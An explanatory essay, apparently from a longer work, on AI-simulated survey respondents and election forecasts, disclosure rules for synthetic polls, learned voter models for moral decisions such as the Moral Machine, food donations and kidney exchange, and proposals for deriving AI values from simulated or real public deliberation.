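Aaru simulates elections by using census data to create AI agents that replicate a district's electorate. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the firm gives each agent hundreds of traits, such as family relationships and aspirations, and lets it read online news similar to what the voter it represents would read. A typical run uses about 5,000 agents and takes 30 to 90 seconds, at less than a tenth of the price of a human survey. Aaru also collects data on people's behavior, such as credit card purchases and food-delivery orders, according to *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026). Aaru has not disclosed how its system works.

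Because the agents follow the news, their answers can change. After the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, a large share of them switched to him at once, and many switched back within hours. Gelman and colleagues' study of the 2012 polls suggests that real voters are probably steadier.

Two of Aaru's claimed successes are very precise. In June 2024 George Latimer beat Jamaal Bowman by 58.7 to 41.3 percent in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York, and Aaru's simulation reportedly came within 371 votes of the result. It reportedly came within 2,000 votes in New York City's mayoral primary the next year. The second claim is hard to interpret because Roytburg puts the turnout at nearly 2 million, but only about 1.1 million people voted in the Democratic primary. The larger figure fits the general election that November better.

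Aaru did less well on the 2024 presidential election. In mid-September it projected that Kamala Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points, but she lost it by 1.5. By the last weekend it gave her a 50.5 percent chance of winning, similar to forecasts based on ordinary polls. The day before the vote it had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but she lost all four.

A few near-perfect forecasts are weak evidence of a forecaster's usual accuracy. Suppose a firm's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. About 8 percent of its forecasts will land within half a point of the result by luck, so if it forecasts 20 races, it has about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one that close. To judge Aaru, one would need a full list of its forecasts, recorded before the votes.

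Ned Koh, one of Aaru's founders, tells clients not to trust the model and offers to rerun a survey they have already done. His favourite example is a survey about wealth that Ernst & Young, an Aaru partner, had conducted with 3,600 people in 30 countries. In that survey, 82 percent said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh, who told Roytburg that "people lie", puts the real share at 20 to 30 percent. Aaru's simulation gave about 40 percent.

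If those figures are right, the simulation was a better guide than the survey to what people do, but a poor guide to what they say. A bank would rather know what people do. A pollster asking whether the country should send troops abroad is trying to find out people's stated views, and has no later purchase to check the answers against.

### The maternal health poll

In August 2024, Heartland Forward, a think tank that Walmart's Walton family created and funds, hired Aaru to find out what Americans in nine states thought about AI. Albergotti noted that news coverage of the results had glossed over the method. A year and a half later, news coverage did so again on a larger scale.

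On 19 March 2026 Heartland Forward launched a campaign to halve maternal deaths in the United States. The think tank announced "new national research" that it said showed broad bipartisan support for reform (Heartland Forward, 2026). The research was another Aaru simulation. Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) put trust in physicians at 52.6 percent and in nurses at 52.1 percent. It also said that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, was not subject to factors like bias.

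The news site Axios covered the launch the same day and reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the people were simulated. It later added an editor's note, quoted in Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, explaining that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm". The corrected article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), still presents Aaru's findings as showing what a majority of people think. Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated another figure from the project, that 88 percent of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, and attributed it to the think tank.

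The result about doctors was too close to 50 percent to support the headline finding. An error of 6.6 points, the average for Verasight's digital twins, could turn 52.6 percent into 46. Aaru's system may be more accurate, but reporting a result to one decimal place is not evidence of that. Weatherby and Recht complained in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, a New York Times essay on the case, that the findings were "made up". That is a little harsh, because a simulation is a prediction and can turn out to be right. But readers of the original story had no way of knowing they were reading a prediction.

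### Electric Twin and the British government

In Britain, the company Electric Twin wants to sell simulated publics to the government. Ben Warner, who advised Boris Johnson on data during the pandemic, founded it with Alex Cooper, who had run mass COVID-19 testing. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Warner recalls that when he worked on climate policy in Downing Street, he lacked survey data on many questions because there was never time to collect it. He also points out that the Treasury can't test its policies in public without moving markets, a problem that a private simulation would avoid.

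The company claims that its models reproduce a population's answers with 96 percent accuracy, 100,000 times faster than a traditional survey. The accuracy figure means little without a definition, since Company A's twins in the tram example scored 92 percent and were still uninformative.

Warner says that procurement rules make the government hard to sell to, even with Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, on the company's board. But *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) cites a report that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, had experimented with synthetic voters. Another entrepreneur, Jon Nash, told Key that his firm was building a tool for a mayoral campaign that would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. He saw very little interest in using synthetic data for policymaking, where it still lacks credibility.

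*AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a test of Electric Twin's system. Researchers from the London School of Economics and New York University put the same questions to 7,755 people from seven online sources, on subjects from grocery shopping to British military intervention in Ukraine. On most questions, the simulated result fell within the range of results from the seven human samples.

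That range could be very wide. On voting intention, the human sources differed by up to 20 points, so a simulation could be 10 points from the middle and still fall inside. Weighting removed more than 80 percent of the differences between sources, so the weighted range is a much stricter test than the raw one. None of the seven was a random sample of the public. Electric Twin paid for the study, and both authors own shares in the company, though they registered their plan in advance. Still, the results suggest that, at least on familiar subjects, someone might not lose much by using this simulation instead of a single cheap online panel.

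### Whether a simulation is a poll

After the Axios story, FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, announced that it would leave out any poll with AI-generated respondents. The site's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives as one reason that polls are meant to measure opinion by asking people, whereas simulations predict what people would say if asked.

The site's other reason is statistical. Averaging polls works because pollsters make partly different mistakes. Simulations tend to draw on the same public texts, demographic assumptions and earlier polls, so their mistakes are likely to be shared. If some of those earlier polls also included simulated respondents, the average could drift from real opinion without anyone noticing.

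The policy also covers polls that mix human and AI respondents. In the week after the Axios story, a firm called the Public Sentiment Institute released a poll that combined 373 people with 114 AI agents. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 5.1 points for 373 respondents and 4.4 for 487. Counting the agents would therefore make the poll look more precise, although no more people had answered it.

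Nate Silver, probably the best-known American poll analyst, also keeps simulations out of his averages. He argues that cheap AI models make original data more valuable. According to Key, Silver said that if he ran a campaign, he would spend more on finding a representative sample of hard-to-reach voters, because his competitors wouldn't have that information.

The companies reply that simulations are cheaper and faster, and that human polls already have serious problems. *The 2024 US Presidential Election POSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) points to nonresponse, which has undermined attempts to correct polls by weighting. Aaru's Cameron Fink predicted in 2024 that traditional polls would no longer exist by the next general election, but pollsters were still publishing many of them in the autumn of 2026.

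Nonresponse is a weakness of polls, but simulations share it if their makers train or check them on surveys that the same people refused to answer. Koh says Aaru avoids this by training on behaviour. The cost argument for simulations is also weaker than it looks, because online panels are already fairly cheap and the groups that cost most to reach are probably the ones that models simulate least accurately (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*).

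A better reply is that polls also depend on models, both for weighting and for estimates by multilevel regression. FiftyPlusOne is consistent on this point, since it also excludes estimates that come purely from statistical models. But a weighted poll still contains new answers. If young men turn against a president this month, some of the young men in the sample will say so, whereas a simulation has to infer the change from the news or from how people reacted in the past. Fintan Smith, a former YouGov researcher, asked Key to imagine party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes and hitting people. He said a language model would have no reference point for how the public would react.

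### Rules on disclosure

In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body in the United States, voted to amend its *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) so that only humans count as respondents. Under the amended code, members should no longer use "poll" or "survey" for data created through AI, and they must identify any AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion. The title "Maternal Health Poll", which Heartland Forward had used three months earlier, would break the new rule.

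AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) also requires researchers to report, along with their results, the number of human responses, how they generated any AI responses, and at which steps a person checked the AI's work. If they combine people and AI in one sample, they must make clear to readers that not all participants were human.

The March draft of the code used the terms "silicon samples" and "synthetic samples", but the final version uses "responses" instead. Rothschild and colleagues, who wrote their report as an AAPOR task force, prefer that word because a simulation doesn't draw anyone from the population and so isn't a form of sampling. They rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in survey research, especially when they fully replace people, and consider them less risky for testing a questionnaire.

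Other bodies have similar rules. The 2025 revision of the international code for market researchers explicitly covers synthetic data and personas, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*. The British Polling Council commits its members to publishing their methods, as set out in its *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, but doesn't judge their quality.

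Such rules would have helped only partly in the Axios case, because Heartland Forward did describe the simulation in its own document and the failure came when a journalist reported the numbers. AAPOR now expects researchers to make such information easy to find without following several links, but it has no authority over news sites. Even when a simulation is disclosed, readers need to know how accurate the method is in order to judge it.

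### The test on 14 Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports one of the few public tests of simulated voters on an election that had not yet happened. The researchers chose 14 competitive Senate races. They adjusted a table of 21 million voter types to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas from it for each state. They used GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

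Most earlier tests used elections or surveys whose results could have been in the model's training data. A model trained on the 2024 Ohio result can reproduce it without simulating any voters. A researcher who knows the result can also keep adjusting the prompt until the answers match, even without intending to cheat. Testing on a future election prevents both problems, but the training data may still include early polls of these races, so the test can't fully distinguish simulating voters from repeating polls.

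| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error once the lean is removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The errors are in the margin between the two candidates, so a forecast of a 2-point win is 8 points off if the candidate wins by 10. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. The third row follows from the first two, because the square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the remaining error. For the synthetic forecasts, 8.3² − 5.7² is about 36, and the square root of that is 6.0. The simulation leaned further in one direction and was also somewhat worse at predicting which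 states would be better or worse for Democrats.

The two methods differed by only one race in the number of winners they called, which means very little. The difference in error size is better evidence, but 14 races in one year, with errors mostly in the same direction, aren't enough to show how the two methods compare in general. Verasight also used early returns from two days after the vote.

To check the results for groups, the researchers compared the simulation with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. Smith and his colleagues at Pew had found exaggerated differences. One possible reason is that Verasight used the model's probabilities, which avoids the exaggeration caused by taking only each persona's most likely answer.

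The errors were largest for young voters, for independents who lean towards neither party, and for people who hadn't voted in 2024. The model had no firm party loyalty or recent vote to go by for many of these people. Its reliance on party and past votes may also explain some of the Republican lean. Verasight had matched its personas to an election that Trump won, and a model like this will tend to underestimate a swing against the president's party.

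### The polls missed too

Human polls also underestimated the Democrats. The final polling averages had them 8.8 points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, and they led by 13.2 in the count of 10 November, according to Verasight. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in the six Senate races rated as toss-ups, all of which Democrats won. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. In Texas, where James Talarico won by 12.1 points, even the New York Times poll understated his margin by 5 points, and YouGov's understated it by 8.1. Averaging the Texas polls would still have given a margin well below the result.

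Verasight sells human surveys. A week before it published the Senate test, it advertised that two national polls using its data had come within about 2 points of the House result. G. Elliott Morris, who co-wrote the test, co-founded FiftyPlusOne, which had already ruled out simulations. The researchers fixed their forecasts early, so they couldn't tune them to the outcome. But they designed the simulation they were testing, and a company with a better one might have beaten the polls.

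Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) also made a synthetic forecast of the same elections, in *Polling Without People*, but erred in the other direction. They gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news, and had them reason in several steps before choosing a candidate. They then used multilevel regression to turn the answers into national and district estimates. The simulation put Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the House vote, while the polling average had them 8.7 points ahead. Compared with the later count, the simulated lead was 5.5 points too high and the polling average 4.5 points too low.

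Jonaitis and colleagues had attributed the gap between their estimate and the polls partly to a leftward bias in the model, but nearly half of the gap turned out to be polling error. The study's design also strongly affected its estimate. Personas with only demographic traits were less favourable to Democrats, and those that read the news seemed more favourable than those that didn't, although that comparison was very uncertain. The two forecasts covered different offices, so they are not directly comparable, but one leaned towards Republicans and the other towards Democrats. A campaign that had bought either forecast in October could not have known which way to correct it.

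## Learned voters for moral decisions: driverless cars, food donations and kidneys

Some researchers have let models of people make decisions, whereas the simulated electorates that companies sell to campaigns only predict what people will do. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) named this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. People choose between pairs of options in practice dilemmas, and a computer learns a model of each person's preferences from those choices. When a new dilemma arises, the models rank the options, a voting rule combines the rankings, and someone acts on the result.

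Each of these models is a short list of numbers showing how much weight a person gives to features such as age or distance, not a language model. It is like a digital twin that can answer only one kind of question. The method suits decisions that are too fast or too frequent to consult the public each time. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) proposed extending the idea to politics by giving every citizen a "voting avatar".

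### Eighteen million choices from the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. A visitor judges 13 dilemmas in a session, each with two possible outcomes that kill different groups of characters. The 20 types of character include pregnant women, female doctors, male athletes and dogs. The dilemmas also vary in whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

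The site's makers wanted to study how people judge such cases, but *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) treated the answers as votes. It used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

They fitted a random-utility model to each person's choices. Such a model assumes that a person gives every option a value, that the value varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the option with the higher value. An option's average value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. The value on a given occasion follows a bell curve around that average. Noothigattu and colleagues set the width of the curve so that the chance of choosing option *x* over option *z* is

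P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*)).

Here *β* is the person's list of weights, *β* · (*x* − *z*) is the difference between the options' average values, and Φ(*t*) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *t*. The computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

Suppose only two features matter, the number of people spared and how many of them were crossing legally. Option A spares two people who crossed against the light, and option B spares one person who crossed legally. A therefore spares one more person than B but one fewer legal crosser.

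| | Weight per person | Weight per legal crosser | A's value minus B's | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Jamal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 58% |
| Kim | 0.1 | 1.4 | −1.3 | 10% |
| Averaged model | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 42% |

A car has a split second to decide and can't run 1.3 million models in that time, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single model in advance. In the example, the averaged model favours B, although two of the three people would probably choose A.

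Kim prevails because her weight on legality is large. Since the bell curve has the same width for everybody, large weights only mean that a person's choices follow a consistent pattern. They don't measure how strongly the person feels. If Ingrid kept the same priorities but answered more consistently, so that both her weights tripled, the averaged model would favour A. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who answer more consistently.

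### Choosing by swap-dominance

With three or more options, different voting rules can pick different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen with their averaged model, using a property they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

A third option, C, spares one person who crossed against the light. In the averaged model, A has an average value of 1.0, B 1.2 and C 0.5. B swap-dominates A because every ranking that puts B above A is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped: B, A, C is at least as common as A, B, C; B, C, A as A, C, B; and C, B, A as C, A, B. Because all the bell curves have the same width, an option with a higher average value always swap-dominates one with a lower value.

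The proof covers any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Every such rule puts the option with the highest average value among its winners. The car's software can therefore skip the vote, add up the scores and choose B.

Averaging avoids the circular result that Ana, Ben and Cora's rankings of a library, a park and a clinic produced, but only because it replaces all the voters with one set of weights. The disputed decision is now how to merge people's weights, and no one votes on that. Kahng and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original method, acknowledge that averaging may significantly reduce accuracy.

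Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models on 3,000 dilemmas. The two picked the same option in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. These figures don't measure how well the individual models match real people, and the researchers could not check the collective choice against real people's choices.

In their simulations of voters with 20 features, 30 choices per voter were enough to find the right collective winner about 75 percent of the time. The Moral Machine has 23 features and only about 14 choices per person, and many different sets of weights will usually fit 14 choices perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that much of this noise cancels out over so many people. They also cite later work by Kim and colleagues, who predicted choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from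 a common distribution. Multilevel regression similarly uses data from some groups of voters to improve its estimates for others.

### Why the Borda count tolerates errors

Kahng and colleagues were designing a system for a food charity, which has few voters and doesn't have to decide in a split second. Each person's model can therefore vote separately, so the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues recommend the Borda count, in which a voter's top choice among *m* options gets *m* − 1 points, the next gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points wins.

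Their reason is that the models make mistakes, and a good rule should give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assume that a model produces a given ranking with probability proportional to *φ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs the ranking puts in the wrong order and *φ* is between 0 and 1. Two neighbours in the true ranking then come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + *φ*), which is 80 percent if *φ* is 0.25. The model will almost never rank an option from near the bottom of the true ranking above the top one.

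Suppose 100 voters rank ten organisations that could receive a donation. Fifty-five put a pantry first and a shelter second, while 45 put the shelter first and the pantry last. The models will swap the two for about 11 of the 55, who rank them next to each other, but not for the 45, who rank them too far apart to confuse.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer the pantry to the shelter | 55 | 44 |
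| Borda points for the pantry | 495 | 484 |
| Borda points for the shelter | 845 | 856 |

A rule based on pairwise majorities would choose the pantry on the true rankings but the shelter on the predicted ones. The Borda count chooses the shelter both times, because each swap moves only one point from one organisation to the other. Kahng and colleagues proved more generally that if two options' average Borda scores differ by enough, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that a large family of majority-based rules lacks this protection.

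The proof treats each voter's errors as independent, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the models share. A rule that is robust to errors also isn't necessarily the right one. In the example, the Borda count reliably picks the shelter, although most people prefer the pantry. Borda also has no clear advantage when rules are judged by how far the winner's total benefit to voters can fall short of the best option's. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives the same upper limit on this shortfall for Borda as for Copeland's rule, which counts how many other options each option beats by majority.

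### A food charity's donors, drivers and staff

The charity was 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose based on convenience, and 20 percent of the organisations were receiving 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

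In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building models with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions described each organisation by features such as travel time, local poverty and how recently it had received food. Participants could then write their own scoring rule, compare it with the learned model, and choose which would vote for them.

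Of the 15 people who finished every session, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. The researchers tested both on 50 new questions for 14 of these people. On average, the learned models predicted 83 percent of a person's answers and the written rules predicted 78 percent, where guessing would get 50. For one volunteer, the learned model got only 56 percent right and the written rule 80 percent. Another participant kept his own rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90. He thought a policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

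A model that reproduces someone's answers may also reproduce habits that the person rejects on reflection. Letting people inspect their models helped them notice such habits, which a test of accuracy could not do. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter.

The participants wanted some groups to have more voting power than others. On average they gave 46 percent to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. There were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member's model counted about five times as much as each recipient representative's.

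Lee and colleagues then replayed 1,760 past donations to compare the system's choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Learned voters |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one recipient taking all) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
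| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so the more equal distribution is not in itself evidence for the learned voters. Their contribution was to send more food to poor areas without longer drives. The replay included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers face, so the gains in real use might be smaller. Under the design, a dispatcher would still choose from the system's top twelve suggestions.

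All the participants said that including several groups made the system seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in the charity. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. The participants had spent hours with the project, and someone who had only received its decisions might feel differently. The people who eat the food took no part. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations as human proxies for them.

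### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. Two such patients can swap donors, and a computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes sets tie, for example when two patients could each swap with a third, who can swap with only one of them.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public how to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers what a kidney allocation policy should and should not consider. The most common suggestions were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Few people would have accepted race as a factor, so the researchers left it out. Another 289 workers then compared eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic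 drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. They chose the young light drinker without cancer in 94 percent of that patient's comparisons, and the older heavy drinker with cancer in 6 percent.

The researchers turned these answers into scores, using a formula in which the chance of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is *pᵢ*/(*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*). The favourite patient has a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer has 0.236, so the predicted chance of choosing the favourite over the patient with cancer is 1/1.236, or 81 percent. The method pools everyone's answers instead of modelling each person separately, so it is closer to a survey than to a vote.

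In simulations of five years of matching, the scores left the total number of transplants about the same but changed who got them. The exchange found a match for the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as for the least favoured type. Almost all of the change was among pairs who were already hard to match, mainly because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

Noothigattu and colleagues had objected that the scores don't measure benefit. If 90 percent of people would save a young patient before an old one, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. That answers the objection for breaking ties, but it also shows that the size of the majority made little difference. A type of patient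 that 55 percent of people preferred would have gained almost as much priority as one that 94 percent preferred.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

All three projects relied on people who had chosen to take part. The size of the Moral Machine's data doesn't correct for that, just as the number of postcards didn't for the *Literary Digest*. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that noise cancels out, but this applies to careless answers, not to a difference between the site's visitors and everyone else. Freedman and colleagues say that online workers may not be representative, and advise against using their scores in a real exchange without involving patients, donors and surgeons.

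The food charity's volunteers weren't representative either, and all but one were white. But they knew the work, and most would be affected by the results. For a small organisation, that is arguably a better qualification than resembling the city's population.

The dilemmas were also artificial. Visitors to the Moral Machine know exactly who will die, whereas a real car would have only probabilities. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argued in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that the site asks people about single crashes even though a car's software sets a policy for all crashes. Someone might spare an athlete over a large man in one imagined crash, yet object to a rule that makes every large person less safe.

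Noothigattu and colleagues accept that using gender or profession to decide who lives is contentious, and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. Their design would use the vote only when no technical measure could avoid the crash and no legal rule settled the matter. This limits the damage from a bad vote, but it doesn't answer Jaques's objection, because the vote would still act as a policy in the remaining cases.

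### Answers that change

Modeling someone's moral preferences assumes that those preferences are fairly stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. As with digital twins, the food charity's models may therefore fall short of 100 percent accuracy partly because people are inconsistent.

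Answers can also depend on how researchers ask. At the food charity, one staff member thought about daily operations and gave priority to travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, but gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule. She chose the model built from her comparisons, because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. If the researchers had used only one method, they would not have known that the other would give her a different proxy.

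### How a minority loses in the average

Averaging weights can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Suppose 70 percent of people care only about how many lives the car saves, 30 percent care only about how many people crossing legally it saves, and both groups' weights are equally large. The averaged model gives lives a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. When the groups disagree, the minority gets its way only if its option's advantage in legal crossers saved is more than 7/3 times the other option's advantage in lives saved. If disagreements of every proportion are equally common, this happens in 26 percent of them, which is less than the minority's 30 percent share.

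The minority does worse as the groups' views move further apart. If the angle between the groups' weights is 150 degrees instead of 90, the minority wins about 13 percent of disputes. At 180 degrees, where the weights are exactly opposed, it wins none. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton proved a similar result in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They also found that when each group misstates its preferences to pull the average its way, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome.

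Lee and colleagues think such manipulation is unlikely in a system like the food charity's, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict, though they say this still needs testing in practice. Their reasoning seems right for a single participant, but less so for an organised group that wants the same thing every time.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the public with several models instead of one, which would at least keep a minority's views visible. The software would then need a rule for combining those models, and their theorem no longer provides one. Letting every person's model vote separately, as at the food charity, doesn't guarantee a minority any influence over decisions either. If 70 percent of the models always prefer one of two options, the other 30 percent lose every time. The system could give the minority its way in 30 percent of disputes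 by following one person's model, picked at random each time, but few people would want chance to decide whom a car hits.

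## Simulated deliberation: a proposal for AI values and a test against a real panel

The food charity's learned voters applied preferences that people already had, whereas members of a mini-public study and discuss a question before they decide, and may change their views. In March 2023 Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people want, proposed that language models imitate this process. He wanted a way to settle how AI systems should answer questions on which reasonable people disagree because their values differ.

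### Leike's four steps

Chatbots already face questions about values, such as whether to tell a racist joke or what to say about abortion. In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Leike (2023) expected later systems to face harder ones, such as which drugs are safe enough to approve. Technology companies mostly settle these questions alone. At OpenAI, employees wrote the content policy and often disagreed about its details. Leike feared that without a better process, profit would determine the answers.

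Under his proposal, a company would first collect chatbot conversations that raise questions of value. It would then pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI assistants to look up facts, and would record the discussions and decisions. Each participant would also write a page or two about what had shaped their opinions, such as their upbringing, politics and firm moral beliefs. Leike preferred this to demographic facts because people in the same demographic group often disagree. The company would fine-tune a language model to predict what each participant said, given that person's background. Finally, copies of the model, given different backgrounds, would discuss a new question, and an aggregation rule would combine their conclusions into one answer.

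The main reason to simulate deliberation is that real panels are too slow and expensive to answer the millions of questions of value an AI system may face. A fairly representative mini-public takes weeks or months and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Leike calculated that GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 200 times cheaper than the fastest typist paid the American minimum wage, so a dollar would buy a discussion that would take people tens of hours. He wanted real people to keep making the important decisions and simulations to give approximate answers to the rest.

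He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that a user could press to dispute it. A simulated mini-public would then discuss whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the simulated panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the company could send the case to a human reviewer and use it in training.

Simulation would also make some voting rules easier to use. Under quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits and uses *n*² of them to cast *n* votes on one question. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single question or one vote on each of a hundred questions. This gives minorities more influence on the questions they care about most, but real voters can get around the rule by trading votes. Whoever runs a simulation can prevent such trades.

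Leike himself listed many weaknesses in the proposal. Most people would take no part, whereas part of the appeal of real mini-publics is that anyone might be picked. The few people whose discussions trained the model would have far more influence than everyone else, and a bad aggregation rule could spoil the result. If a decision turned out badly, people could read the transcript but couldn't hold anyone responsible. Models also pick up stereotypes from their training text, and in 2023 it was technically hard to make a simulated participant learn about a subject and change its position as a person would.

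Checking whether simulated panels reached the same decisions as real ones came closest to measuring what he cared about. It was also the most expensive measure, because each comparison required a real mini-public.

### Consulting real people instead

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models with a constitution, a written list of principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's employees had put together the existing constitution, and in 2023 the company wanted to see what the public would write. In this approach, unlike in Leike's proposal, real people choose the principles and a model only applies them to individual cases.

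*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans used Polis, a website for large group discussions, where they voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI because trial runs without the screening had produced confused statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged irrelevant or offensive.

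To choose among these, the software sorted participants who voted alike into two opinion groups. For each statement, it then multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. Suppose the groups make up 80 and 20 percent of participants. If 99 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one support a statement, it has 87 percent support overall but scores only 0.40. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, even though the first has slightly more support overall.

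This rule protects a minority from principles it rejects, but it leaves disputed questions unanswered. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, neither a statement that put the common good above individual rights nor one that put individual liberty above collective welfare won over both groups. Leike had designed his simulated panels for such disputes.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on it did as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 points less similar than the other model's to those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is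 because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, training the model to follow a principle of impartiality that Americans endorsed made it a worse proxy for their opinions.

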